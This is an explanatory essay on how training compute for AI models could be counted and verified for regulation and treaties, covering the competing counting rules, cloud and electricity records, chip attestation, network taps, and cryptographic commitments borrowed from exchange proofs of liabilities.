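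Different companies can also carry out runs in the same chain. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could modify it using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which alone exceeds the European threshold, and still not count as a provider.

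### Which work belongs to a model

Erben and colleagues propose counting training techniques by default. Under their proposal, a doubtful technique counts if its computation directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. The European Commission starts from the broader principle that developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then lists exemptions.

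Both approaches include fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) because it changes the parameters. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, only 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

Reinforcement learning can add far more compute. The model generates attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to train the model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the model makes ten attempts of equal length and the developer trains on only one, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every six used in training. A record of only the training step would leave out more than three quarters of the compute.

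Generating data can take an even larger share of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to train on it. Erben and colleagues count the compute used to generate such data because the data depend on the current state of the model. This compute also counts under the European Commission's rule for privately generated data.

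The two rules differ on synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute for generating it if other developers could reuse the data, though they note that the AI Act's recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The European Commission counts it unless the data are public, and a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must include the compute for all 100. According to Epoch AI, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as its pretraining budget, an unusually high share.

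Both rules have drawbacks. Under the Commission's rule, a developer can lower its total by publishing the data, even though the model learns the same from it. A developer that buys private data may also not know how much compute the seller used. Under the rule of Erben and colleagues, a developer can lower its total by moving work from training to data generation.

In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, often called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Neither rule counts the compute that went into training the teacher. A practical reason is that one teacher can train many students, and nobody knows how to divide its compute among them. But a student's total is then a poor measure of the computation behind its abilities. The Commission also exempts the training of reward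 models, which score attempts in reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI makes a similar objection to that.

Counting rules differ most for combined models. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model's compute, which gives 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission would count the compute that went into all the combined parameters, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could exploit their default by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

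The two rules differ much less on other combinations. When a developer merges models trained on different data into a single set of parameters, Erben and colleagues add up the compute unique to each model and count any shared base once. They also add up the compute of separately trained parts, such as a text model and an image model that a developer joins before release.

Adding up the totals for models that share a base model counts the base model's compute more than once. Suppose three products start from a base model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and each receives another 10^25. Each product's correct total is 6 × 10^25, because a training run can properly count towards several models. The three totals add up to 1.8 × 10^26, but the developer used only 8 × 10^25. A scheme therefore has to state whether it is totalling the compute behind a model or the compute a developer used in a given period.

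| Work or margin | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable synthetic data | Excluded | Counted unless public | Not addressed |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Excluded | Not addressed |
| Joining separately trained models | All counted, but only the largest in a mixture-of-experts | All counted | All counted if trained further together |
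| Failed and exploratory runs | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Tolerance | Items below 20% in all need no detailed tracking | 30% error | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% |

The 20% allowance would work poorly in a scheme built on individual records. If a developer leaves out everything the allowance covers, a true total of 1.2 × 10^26 could appear in the records as just over 9.6 × 10^25.

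### Failed and exploratory runs

All three sets of rules exclude failed and exploratory runs, which probably removes more compute than any other exemption. Before the final run, companies test ideas at various scales and train models that they never release. In Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu reach the conclusion in the title using new evidence that followed the stock market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

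Erben and colleagues defend the exclusion by comparing such experiments to earlier published research, which also helps a developer without becoming part of the model. The comparison is reasonable for small experiments, but less convincing if a developer carries out five full-size runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, releases the best model and reports 4 × 10^25. When a developer keeps 10 samples out of 100, the European Commission counts all 100, because the developer needed them to find the 10. By the same reasoning, all five runs would count.

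The Commission exempts research only if its sole contribution to the model is what people learn from it, so the Commission might not accept the developer's figure. But that test depends on what people did with the results, which an inspector can hardly establish from a log. Developers also decide for themselves which branches to call discarded, and each exemption gives them another way to leave out compute that they would rather not report. Counting all the compute used in development prevents most of these omissions, but it penalises careful experimentation and makes the total a worse guide to what the model can do.

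### One history, three totals

Suppose a developer trains a large model that it never releases, uses it to write private training text, and then trains a smaller model for release. The table gives the compute in units of 10^25 FLOP. The first rule follows Erben and colleagues, the second follows the European Commission, and the third counts all development.

| Work | Compute used | Parameter rule | Capability rule | Whole-development rule |
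|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and a failed run | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Training the unreleased model | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Generating private training text | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pretraining the released model | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Updating parameters in reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **11** | **19** |

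The released model took 9 × 10^25, 1.1 × 10^26 or 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on the counting rule. The records are accurate and complete, and each rule has serious arguments behind it. The model is below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP under the first rule and above it under the other two. If the developer committed to all six figures, it could use the first rule to produce a valid zero-knowledge proof that its total is below the threshold, and a critic with access to the same figures could use either of the other rules to produce an equally valid proof that the total is above it.

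A developer that chooses the counting rule after its runs can therefore choose the total it reports, so the rule needs to be published before the runs begin. It has to cover what counts and how to convert between chips and formats. The European Commission warns that its list of exemptions may change as technology evolves, so each record should name the version of the rule that applied when the run began.

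Records should also keep the parts separate. If the developer in the example records six separate entries, anyone allowed to see them can later recalculate the total under another rule, which they couldn't do from the total of 9 alone. Each entry would also need to identify any other runs whose parameters or data were used in that run, because a discarded experiment can become part of a released model months later.

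Separate entries are harder to produce from hardware records. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method to regulators because it is simple and reveals less about how a company trains its models. But they point out that the method can't separate several processes on the same chip, so a developer might have to run counted and uncounted work on different machines. Even when a chip's log shows that the chip was busy, whoever writes the record still has to state what the work was for.

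## Receipts: who records a run

A developer that leaves out one of its own runs has no reason to complain about the omission, unlike a voter whose ballot is lost. When the developer trains a model on its own machines, it knows the true size of the run, its software writes the record, and its staff add up the total.

If a developer signs a receipt for its own run, the signature proves who made the statement, which may help a prosecutor later. But the receipt is no better evidence of the run's size than a press release. A receipt adds evidence only if someone other than the developer made it or holds it. An outsider who holds a copy can stop the developer from changing the figure later. To catch a figure that was false from the start, an outsider must measure something and have no reason to lie about the result.

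| Issuer | What it records | When | What this shows about compute | Whom outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chips, hours, model size, purpose of the job | During the run or afterwards | The full figure, if true | The developer |
| Cloud company | Chips and hours rented, often power and network traffic | During the rental | An upper limit | The cloud company |
| Electricity supplier | Energy delivered to the site | Continuously | Roughly how busy the site was | The supplier and its meter |
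| Chip | A signed statement of the code it ran | While the code runs | What one chip did | The chip's maker and supply chain |
| Network tap | Hashes of the traffic between machines | As the traffic passes | Nothing until someone repeats the work | Whoever builds, installs and guards the tap |

### The developer's own log

Large training jobs routinely produce records. The software that assigns work to chips logs which chips ran the job and for how long, and the job regularly saves copies of the model so that it can resume after a fault. No outsider has records this detailed, and only the developer's log includes the purpose of each job, which every counting rule depends on.

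The log is more useful if the developer commits to it during the run. Suppose a run uses 10^24 FLOP a day, and the developer sends a regulator a hash of each day's log. After 95 days, the developer decides to add reinforcement learning that will use another 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26. If it now wanted to understate the compute used on earlier days, the altered logs would not match the hashes the regulator already holds. If the developer had instead compiled the log at the end, it could have made the entries add up to any total.

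Daily hashes therefore force a dishonest developer to start falsifying its records before it knows which false figures it will need. They do little against a company that plans from the first day to keep its reported total under a threshold by understating every entry by a third.

### What a cloud company knows

A cloud company wants payment for every hour its chips were in use, and its customer doesn't want to pay for hours it never had, so both check the bill. Few, if any, other records of training compute are checked as closely by parties with opposing interests.

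Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what cloud companies record, drawing partly on six interviews with large and small ones. They judge it very difficult or impossible for customers to alter the billing data, which cover the type of hardware and the hours of use. The companies also log each cluster's power use and network traffic, and some log how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Customers can distort these readings by changing how a job runs, though this would probably slow it down. Names and addresses are easier to fake. Code, training data and model settings stay private by design, so the cloud company can't count a model's parameters or tokens.

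Multiplying the number of chips by hours and peak speed gives the most computation a customer could have done. Heim and colleagues call this the compute budget, and no single run can exceed it. The budget can rule out a large run more easily than it can confirm one. If a company's only supplier billed it for 1,000 H100s for a year, the company can't have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, because even at full speed in FP8 those chips would have performed only 6.2 × 10^25.

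A company that rented 40,000 H100s for 60 days and ran them at 40% utilisation in BF16 would have performed about 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company declares a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the bill can't disprove it, since the company may have used the chips to answer users' requests the rest of the time. The bill would, however, disprove a claim to have rented only 25,000 chips.

Readings from inside the cluster can narrow the range. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to differ from other work by keeping tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant level, exchanging data between them in regular patterns and sending little to the internet. They cite a classifier that distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using a data set of more than 3,000 jobs. But the researchers who made such data sets mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware,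 and nobody was trying to fool them. A 5% error rate may also be too high if each error can lead a regulator to investigate a customer.

If a customer splits a run between two suppliers, each bill may fall short of 10^26 operations, so Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to track the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total computation used. Someone who rents 25,000 H100s can reach 10^26 operations within months, so the supplier could flag the account after a week. Cloud companies also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can reveal that machines elsewhere took part in the same run.

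This works best when the cloud company and the developer are separate businesses, but for the largest developers they often aren't. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at the biggest cloud companies or in partnership with them. OpenAI worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google, while Meta mainly supplied its own computing power. When one department provides chips to another, no outside customer has a reason to question the bill, and the same management controls both sets of figures.

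Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to in-house suppliers too, so that a company could not avoid them by calling its usage internal. A regulator could then request documents and question people. But an in-house supplier and the developer would still lack the opposed interests that make an outside supplier's bill believable. A partner with a stake in the developer's success is somewhere between an in-house supplier and an independent one.

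Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud companies for the data and submit it as proof of compliance. A European regulator would then not need to compel a data centre in Texas to hand it over. Developers with something to hide would presumably not ask for the data, so the voluntary version would mainly help honest companies be believed.

### The electricity meter

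An electricity supplier also wants payment in full, and it usually has no stake in the developer's AI models. Its meter measures the whole site's electricity use, including that of machines the developer never mentioned.

Suppose a site draws 35 megawatts when its 25,000 chips are training and 10 megawatts when they are idle. The developer says that it trained for 12 days out of 116 and left the chips idle for the rest. The site should then have used about 35 gigawatt-hours. If the meter shows 97 gigawatt-hours, the chips were busy the whole time. But if the developer says they were serving customers for the other 104 days, a monthly reading gives no reason to doubt it.

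More frequent readings would help somewhat. Erben and colleagues note that a regulator would need fairly detailed energy data to estimate hours of use. Researchers have classified computing jobs from their power draw alone. Converting energy into FLOP is harder because, as Heim and colleagues point out, power does not rise in proportion to performance. Someone would also have to calibrate each type of chip. A site with its own gas turbines may have no outside meter.

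### Signatures from the chip

The chip itself could keep the record. Many recent processors, including NVIDIA's H100, have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which keeps code and data private even from the machine's owner. It can also sign a statement of the code it is running with a secret key stored in the chip, a process called attestation. Anyone with the maker's public information can check the signature without seeing the rest of the data.

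For training compute, the chip might sign a record of how many operations it performed and when. Chips already have counters that engineers use to measure performance. Heim and colleagues report some work on using attestation to prove how much compute a training job used, but say this is less explored than using it to audit finished models. In 2024 nobody had fully validated either use of attestation in production.

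Even perfect attestation covers only one chip at a time. A run on 25,000 chips would produce 25,000 signed statements. If the developer submitted only 15,000, all of those would still be genuine. To notice the missing 10,000, the regulator would need to know how many chips the run used. The counter also doesn't show what the operations were for, unless the signed statement identifies the training code.

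Attestation requires a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento to trust the chip's maker instead of the developer. This may be an improvement when the maker is NVIDIA, which sells to most of the competing developers and would gain little by helping one of them understate a run. Attestation helps much less with Google, which trains models on chips it designs itself, because the regulator would still have to trust the developer.

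This approach probably fails between hostile governments. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers it unlikely that either side would trust commercial vendors to resist a foreign government, or even their own. Researchers have found weaknesses in secure hardware before, and no accepted method can prove that a chip has none. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

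### Taps on the network

A network tap records what passes between machines, so the record doesn't depend on trusting the AI chips. The technology is ordinary. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to tap, timestamp and record its trading traffic. It is hard to build a tap that a government can trust inside a rival's data centre and that the rival can trust won't be used to steal anything.

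In June 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, published a working draft by Cankaya that proposes a full design. The paper starts from a possible agreement between the United States and China, and assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies collude to cheat. Cankaya expects that checking only total training FLOP would not be enough for such an agreement, so the design aims to identify every pass of data through a model, which is far more than a compute total requires.

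If, for example, a Chinese agency wants to check a data centre in the United States, engineers first draw a boundary around a group of servers and put a tap on every cable that crosses it. An optical splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, gives the tap a copy of the light in the cable. Both sides can inspect the splitter under a microscope. The tap hashes passing traffic in batches and signs the hashes. It runs no software and can't interpret the traffic, so an attacker has few ways to compromise it.

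Only the signed hashes leave the building. The agency's tap could hide stolen data in its output, so a splitter gives the developer a copy of that output, and the developer checks each hash by recalculating it from its own copy of the traffic. The developer's equipment then retransmits the signal, which removes anything hidden in the light or its timing. Because the developer could tamper with the hashes at this step, another splitter returns the outgoing signal to the tap for comparison.

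The developer keeps the plaintext, which is the traffic itself, or whatever is needed to reproduce that traffic. It also writes a list of claims about what the hashes represent, for example that one range is a reply to a user and the next is a file download. The agency uses this list to decide what to check and doesn't have to believe it.

The agency later chooses hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed facility inside the developer's data centre. The developer supplies the matching plaintext and the details needed to repeat the computation. At least three sets of computers, with different hardware, software and supply chains, then check the sample separately. The developer trusts one set, the agency another, and a third party another. Each set confirms that the plaintext gives the committed hash, repeats the computation and compares the output.

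If all three agree, the agency learns only the agreed minimum, such as which hashes passed. This resembles CIVET, a nuclear warhead inspection system that analyses sensitive radiation data and releases only a pass or fail. The AI facility would hold more valuable secrets, including model weights and customers' data, so Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. But the facility could be as small as three racks of servers, which would make it easier to guard than the whole site.

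Quickly repeating a large computation requires AI chips that neither side can fully trust. The design therefore pairs them with a small, simple computer that its owner does trust. This computer gives the AI chips the inputs but withholds the output that the developer claimed, so a corrupted chip can't copy that output to fake a match.

A failed check can mean different things. A developer that can't produce plaintext matching a hash has failed outright. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the developer may have lied or something may have broken, and the two sides have to investigate. If the three sets of computers disagree among themselves, no result leaves the facility, and the disagreement needs its own investigation. A dishonest agency could cause faults deliberately to leak information, since whether a result appears conveys one bit. Cankaya would therefore set a limit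 on faults in advance.

### What sampling adds, and why training is harder

Random sampling works better here than expected from the comparison with elections, because the tap splits each run into very many small records. If a third of the records come from undeclared training under false labels, ten random checks have a 98% chance of including at least one.

More checks are needed when a smaller fraction of records is false, but not when the data centre is larger. By Cankaya's figures, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one false record if 1% of records are false, and 3,000 checks have the same chance if 0.1% are. These figures assume that every check of a false record exposes it. Cankaya adds that detection doesn't have to be certain to deter an adversary who wants to stay hidden. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting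 caught exceeds the expected gain.

The design suits inference (running a finished model) much better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model to users, and the traffic across their boundary is largely prompts and replies. In a training run, tens of thousands of chips constantly exchange updates. Nearly all of this traffic would stay inside a boundary around the whole cluster, so a tap there would record mostly data going in and copies of the model coming out.

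The alternative is to tap the links inside the cluster, which carry far more data. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost, while taps inside it would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% and would probably have to sample the traffic. The working paper's target is for the whole retrofit to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, and ideally less than 1%, which internal taps alone could use up.

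A hash of network traffic also contains no count of operations. To count them, an inspector has to establish what computation produced the traffic, either by rerunning a sample of the work or by using one of the proof systems that take tap data as input. Cankaya suggests comparing the chips' output with a simulation of how much memory and computing capacity the declared work should have used. That comparison might expose a developer that declares only half the work its machines performed, but Cankaya leaves the details to research that others have not yet published.

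The physical requirements are also considerable. Cameras or guards have to watch the taps, inspectors have to sample the components, and sensors have to detect radio or sound signals that might carry data around the taps. A treaty might justify these measures, but they are hard to imagine under California's current law, which doesn't even require a compute figure.

### Objections and replies

Cankaya published the design to attract criticism. One of the readers who criticized it in response to the paper's online version argued that repeating a computation exactly is much harder than the design implies. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101.

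AI chips perform huge numbers of such additions in parallel. The critic wrote that to reproduce a result, a developer would have to control every piece of software involved and recheck it after each update. This would burden honest work as much as cheating and encourage companies to move serious work to unmonitored machines.

Cankaya replied that inference software usually gives identical results under fixed conditions, and had tested this by repeating the same computations. According to Cankaya, true randomness comes only from operations that update the same number in an unpredictable order, and developers can avoid those. They also need to record settings such as the chip type, the software version and how the work was divided. The only setting that changes constantly is the number of requests the chips process together, which is a single integer. Cankaya noted that DeepSeek already uses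 fully deterministic inference code for its V4 model.

The critic accepted this for inference but not for training. Each training step starts from the state the previous one left, so an inspector can't pick a step at random and repeat it from a short prompt. They need a copy of the model and of the training software's working data at that point. Cankaya also calls training and inference verification "different beasts". He would begin with inference and rely on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. That order is sensible for a treaty, but it delays the training verification needed to check a compute total.

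Another commenter worried about false alarms. The design uses AI inspectors to judge what a sampled computation was for, and they will sometimes be wrong. If a verifier checks 3,000 samples a day and the inspectors wrongly flag one in 1,000, they will raise three false alarms every day. People would soon learn to dismiss the alarms, and could then miss real cheating. The critic of reproducibility also argued that the error rate limits how well any procedure for handling alarms can work.

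Cankaya's paper recognises the problem and proposes testing the system to learn which false alarms are typical. It also proposes agreeing in advance on investigative steps that end in a finding of either error or malice. It doesn't specify those steps, so the critics seem to be right that this part of the proposal is unfinished. A scheme that only counted compute would be easier to run because investigators would not need to judge whether a model had helped with fraud or propaganda, though they would still have to tell training from other work.

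Another question was whether the design rules out training across several data centres. One commenter suggested that it could work if every site had taps and the hashes leaving one site matched those arriving at the next. Cankaya called this tricky because the links carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to secure. The proposed answer is to treat each site separately and sample the fibres between them, so that the developer can't predict which link the verifier will read or when. Cankaya also expects future clusters to be large enough to make training across sites unnecessary, but Erben and colleagues already include networking details for geographically distributed training among the evidence that a developer could give a regulator.

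Taps can also cover only the data centres that the verifier knows about. When a commenter raised this, Cankaya agreed that it was a very important problem but left it outside the design. Within known data centres, inspecting samples of chips for undeclared work could supplement the system.

### How ready the hardware is

Engineers are building parts of this system, but nobody has a complete one. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

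Amodo Design gives three examples of claims that such systems might verify: that chips are doing only inference, that they are running a particular approved model, and that training follows agreed code and data. It does not list a compute total. The omission may partly reflect a lack of demand, since Amodo says it needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most.

The firm has also graded the work that remains for a tap-based plan. According to *Fides*, an open-source project that simulates part of such a system, Amodo's status report covers 17 areas of engineering. It lists four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track, and grades memory wiping "uncertain". These add up to 18, so either a figure is wrong or one area is counted twice, but in both cases most areas were not started or not on track. New types of tap had not been started, and the security of the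 servers that repeat computations was not on track.

*Fides* shows that repeated checks can quickly raise the chance of detecting hidden training. In its demonstration, a simulated device hides a training step in batches of ordinary inference. Checking one batch has about a 46% chance of catching it, and checking ten raises the chance to more than 99.7%. However, the traffic is synthetic, and according to the project's documentation, the classifier can't withstand a determined opponent.

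Amodo has published measurements for memory wiping, which is meant to stop a developer from keeping undeclared work on a machine between checks. The verifier specifies numbers that fill the machine's memory, then asks for the contents of random locations. The machine has to answer faster than it could recalculate the numbers or fetch them from elsewhere. If it answers correctly in time, it must have stored the numbers, which leaves little room for anything else.

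The method works on a small scale. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports that a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. From tests on server hardware, the firm estimates that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's larger GB200 system, excluding its disks, would take 43 minutes. These figures are corrected, because the first version of the analysis left out part of the security requirement.

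Disks are much slower to wipe. A drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 and took more than an hour and a half to fill its one terabyte. At that speed, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take over 24 hours. Amodo Design is considering writing to several disks at once, wiping only part of each system at a time, or moving the disks out of the trays. Even without disks, a daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3% of a machine's time. The firm also hasn't yet worked out how to wipe the network switches, which have their own memory.

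## Adding hidden figures into a public total

Someone has to add up the compute used in each run, whoever records it. Hash commitments would keep a developer's figures secret, but nobody could check the addition from the hashes, because the hashes of 38 and 9 have no useful relation to the hash of 47.

With Pedersen commitments, which the cryptographer Torben Pedersen introduced in 1991, an outsider can multiply the commitments to several hidden numbers and get a commitment to their sum.

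### Multiplying commitments to add figures

The method relies on a rule from school algebra. Multiplying two powers of the same number adds their exponents, so g^38 × g^9 = g^47. To commit to a run of size x, the developer draws a random number r and computes

C = g^x × h^r

where g and h are public numbers that stay the same for every run. Multiplying the commitments for three runs gives

C₁ × C₂ × C₃ = g^(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) × h^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

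which is a commitment to the total size, with the total of the random numbers as its random part.

The calculation takes place in a group, here a finite set of numbers in which results wrap round like the hours on a clock. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015), a scheme for cryptocurrency exchanges, used the group behind Bitcoin's signatures, which has about 2^256 elements. A much smaller group is enough to show the method, with g equal to 4 and h equal to 9, where you divide each product by 107 and keep the remainder.

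Suppose a developer has done three runs of 38, 9 and 3, in units of 10^24 FLOP, and draws the random numbers 20, 7 and 12.

| Run | Size | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 20 | 13 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 14 |
| C | 3 | 12 | 100 |
| All three | 50 (sum) | 39 (sum) | 10 (product) |

The developer posts the commitments 13, 14 and 100. Later it publishes the total, 50, and the sum of the random numbers, 39. An outsider multiplies 13 × 14 × 100 to get 18,200, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 107. The outsider then calculates 4^50 × 9^39, which also leaves 10, so the total is correct. If the developer had announced 45 instead, the second calculation would have left 37.

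No one can learn anything about the individual runs from the commitments alone. For every possible size of run A, some random number would also have produced 13, so even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't recover the 38.

That same fact lets a developer cheat if it knows the exponent that links g and h. In the toy group, 9 equals 4^17. A developer that knows this can claim that run A had size 4 and random number 22, because 4^4 × 9^22 also leaves 13. This removes 34 units from the run without changing the posted commitment. In a group of 2^256 elements, nobody knows a practical way to find the exponent from g and h, but someone who chooses h can pick the exponent first and compute h from it. Dagher and colleagues avoided this by deriving h from a hash of the word "Provisions". For training compute, a regulator or a published standard should fix h in a similar way, since a developer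 that chose its own h could alter any of its figures later.

Adding up hidden run sizes is simpler than ElectionGuard's tally, because a developer already knows the size of each of its runs and can open the total without guardians.

### Negative entries and range proofs

A dishonest developer could post a fourth commitment for a made-up run with a negative size. A size of −41 would reduce the total from 50 to 9, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold of 10^25.

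In the toy group, exponents wrap round at 53, so adding 12 has the same effect as subtracting 41. The commitment to the false entry of 12, with 3 as its random number, is 4^12 × 9^3, which leaves a remainder of 83. The product of all four commitments leaves 81, and so does 4^9 × 9^42, so the outsider's check passes with a published total of 9.

A range proof prevents this by showing that a hidden number lies between two limits without revealing the number. Dagher and colleagues build theirs from binary digits. The number 38 is 100110 in binary, or 32 + 4 + 2. The developer commits to each of the six digits separately and proves that each is either 0 or 1. Anyone can then raise the commitment for the first digit to the power 32, the next to the power 16 and so on, and multiply the results to get a commitment to the whole number. Six binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 63. In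 the full-sized group, −41 wraps round to a number of 256 binary digits, so the developer could not produce a six-digit proof for it.

The limits must also be low enough to keep the total below the size of the group. In the toy group, two genuine runs of 38 and 20 add up to 58, which looks the same as 5. Dagher and colleagues allow 51 binary digits for each balance, and their group is so large that the total could not wrap round with fewer than 2^205 accounts. Thirty binary digits would be enough for training runs if the unit were 10^20 FLOP, since they could represent a run of up to about 10^29 FLOP.

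Range proofs account for most of the data and computing time. In *Provisions*, the proofs for 2 million customers took up less than 20 gigabytes, and one machine produced them in a few hours. That is less than 10 kilobytes per customer. At the same size per run, a developer with 10,000 runs would need to publish less than 100 megabytes of proofs. In *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities*, Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues (2020) expected newer range proofs to be hundreds of times smaller.

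With a range proof, the developer can also keep the total secret. California's threshold is 100 in these units. An outsider can divide g^100 by the product of the commitments to get a commitment to 100 minus the total. If the developer proves that this difference is a small number of at least 1, the total must be below the threshold. Dagher and colleagues use the same step to show, without revealing either amount, that an exchange owns more than it owes.

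### What a correct sum proves

If the sum and the range proofs are valid, every posted commitment contains a whole number within the limits, and those numbers add up to the published total. This holds as long as nobody knows the exponent that links g and h. These checks establish nothing else, so a developer whose real runs were 38, 9 and 3 could pass with false records.

| Sizes in the posted commitments | Published total | Sum | Range proofs | Problem |
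|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38, 9, 3 | 50 | Correct | Valid | None |
| 38, 9, 3 | 45 | Wrong | Valid | False addition |
| 38, 9, 3, −41 | 9 | Correct | Impossible for −41 | Negative entry |
| 20, 9, 3 | 32 | Correct | Valid | Run A understated |
| 9, 3 | 12 | Correct | Valid | Run A missing |

The mathematics can detect false addition and negative entries, but like the simpler tools described earlier, it can't detect an understated or missing run. Cryptocurrency exchanges have the same problem and rely on their customers to notice false or missing entries.

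### How exchanges prove what they owe

A cryptocurrency exchange holds its customers' coins and records how much it owes each customer. If it has lost some of the coins, it can hide the loss by understating its debts, much as a developer can appear to stay under a threshold by understating its compute. Mt. Gox, once the largest Bitcoin exchange, collapsed in 2014 after losing more than $450 million of its customers' assets.

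According to Princeton CITP's *Provisions*, Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell had already proposed a remedy in 2013. It is a Merkle tree that also adds up the balances, now usually called a Merkle sum tree. Suppose Alice has 5 coins at an exchange, Bob has 3, Carol has 4 and Dan has 2. Each customer's entry contains their balance and a single hash computed from the balance, their identity and a random number. The node above Alice and Bob contains their sum, 8, and the node above Carol and Dan contains 6. The root contains 14, which the exchange publishes as the total it owes customers.

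To check her balance, Alice receives Bob's entry, with his name removed, and the node above Carol and Dan. She adds 5 and 3, then 8 and 6, recomputing the hashes as she goes, and checks that the result matches the published root. The exchange could still hold fewer coins than it owes, but CoinDesk's *How To Prove That Exchanges Really Have Your Money* reported Maxwell's argument that the scheme, if used well, would prevent exchanges from hiding this.

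Exchanges disliked how much information the tree revealed. Alice learns that some other customer has exactly 3 coins, and everyone learns the size of the business. *Privacy-Protecting Proof of Reserves without the Moon-Math and without the backup angst* (Todd, 2014) quotes a representative of the exchange Kraken who thought the information wasn't worth the loss of security and privacy and recommended a private auditor's report instead.

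*Provisions* responded to this objection. The exchange posts a list of Pedersen commitments, one for each customer, and privately gives each customer the random number used in theirs. Customers can check their own entries, and anyone can multiply all the commitments together to get a commitment to the total debt. Dagher and colleagues also describe an optional tree version, in which each node holds the product of the two commitments below it.

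Later researchers applied the idea outside finance. *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities*, by Chalkias and colleagues at Facebook, suggests using it for reports of offensive content, votes of disapproval and counts of virus cases. *Transparent Electricity Pricing with Privacy* (2021) shows how an electricity retailer can prove to each user that their hidden figure is part of a sum. *TAP* (2022) builds on the same kind of tree for data services in general.

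In all the applications that Chalkias and colleagues consider, whoever publishes the total has no reason to make it larger. The schemes therefore don't stop an exchange from inventing customers, and some exchanges might add customers with a balance of zero to hide how many real ones they have. A developer near a legal threshold also has no reason to overstate its total, but one that wants to impress investors with its computing power, or to exaggerate how much compute it spends on safety research, could add runs that never took place.

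*Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) reports that Binance, Kraken, OKX and Gate.io now offer proofs of this kind. Binance uses an ordinary Merkle tree with a short zero-knowledge proof that the balances in it add up to the committed total. A 32-core machine reportedly takes about a minute to produce this proof for 700 customers. That is slow for an exchange with millions of customers, but few developers would have more than a few thousand runs to report.

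### A tree that every customer could check in vain

In Maxwell's original tree, each node's hash covers the sum of the two balances below it, but not the two balances separately. Alice can't check Bob's balance against his hash without his random number, so she has to accept whatever balance the exchange reports for him. The exchange can therefore report different balances for the same account to different customers.

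*Security Analysis of Summa's Proof of Solvency Protocol* explains that a dishonest exchange can record the larger of the two balances below a node instead of their sum. The node above Alice and Bob then contains 5 instead of 8, the node above Carol and Dan contains 4 instead of 6, and the root contains 5 instead of 14. The exchange tells Alice that her neighbour has 0 and Bob that his has 2. Alice adds 5 and 0, Bob adds 3 and 2, and both get the expected 5. If the exchange lies similarly about the other nodes, all four customers can follow their paths to the root and find no error.

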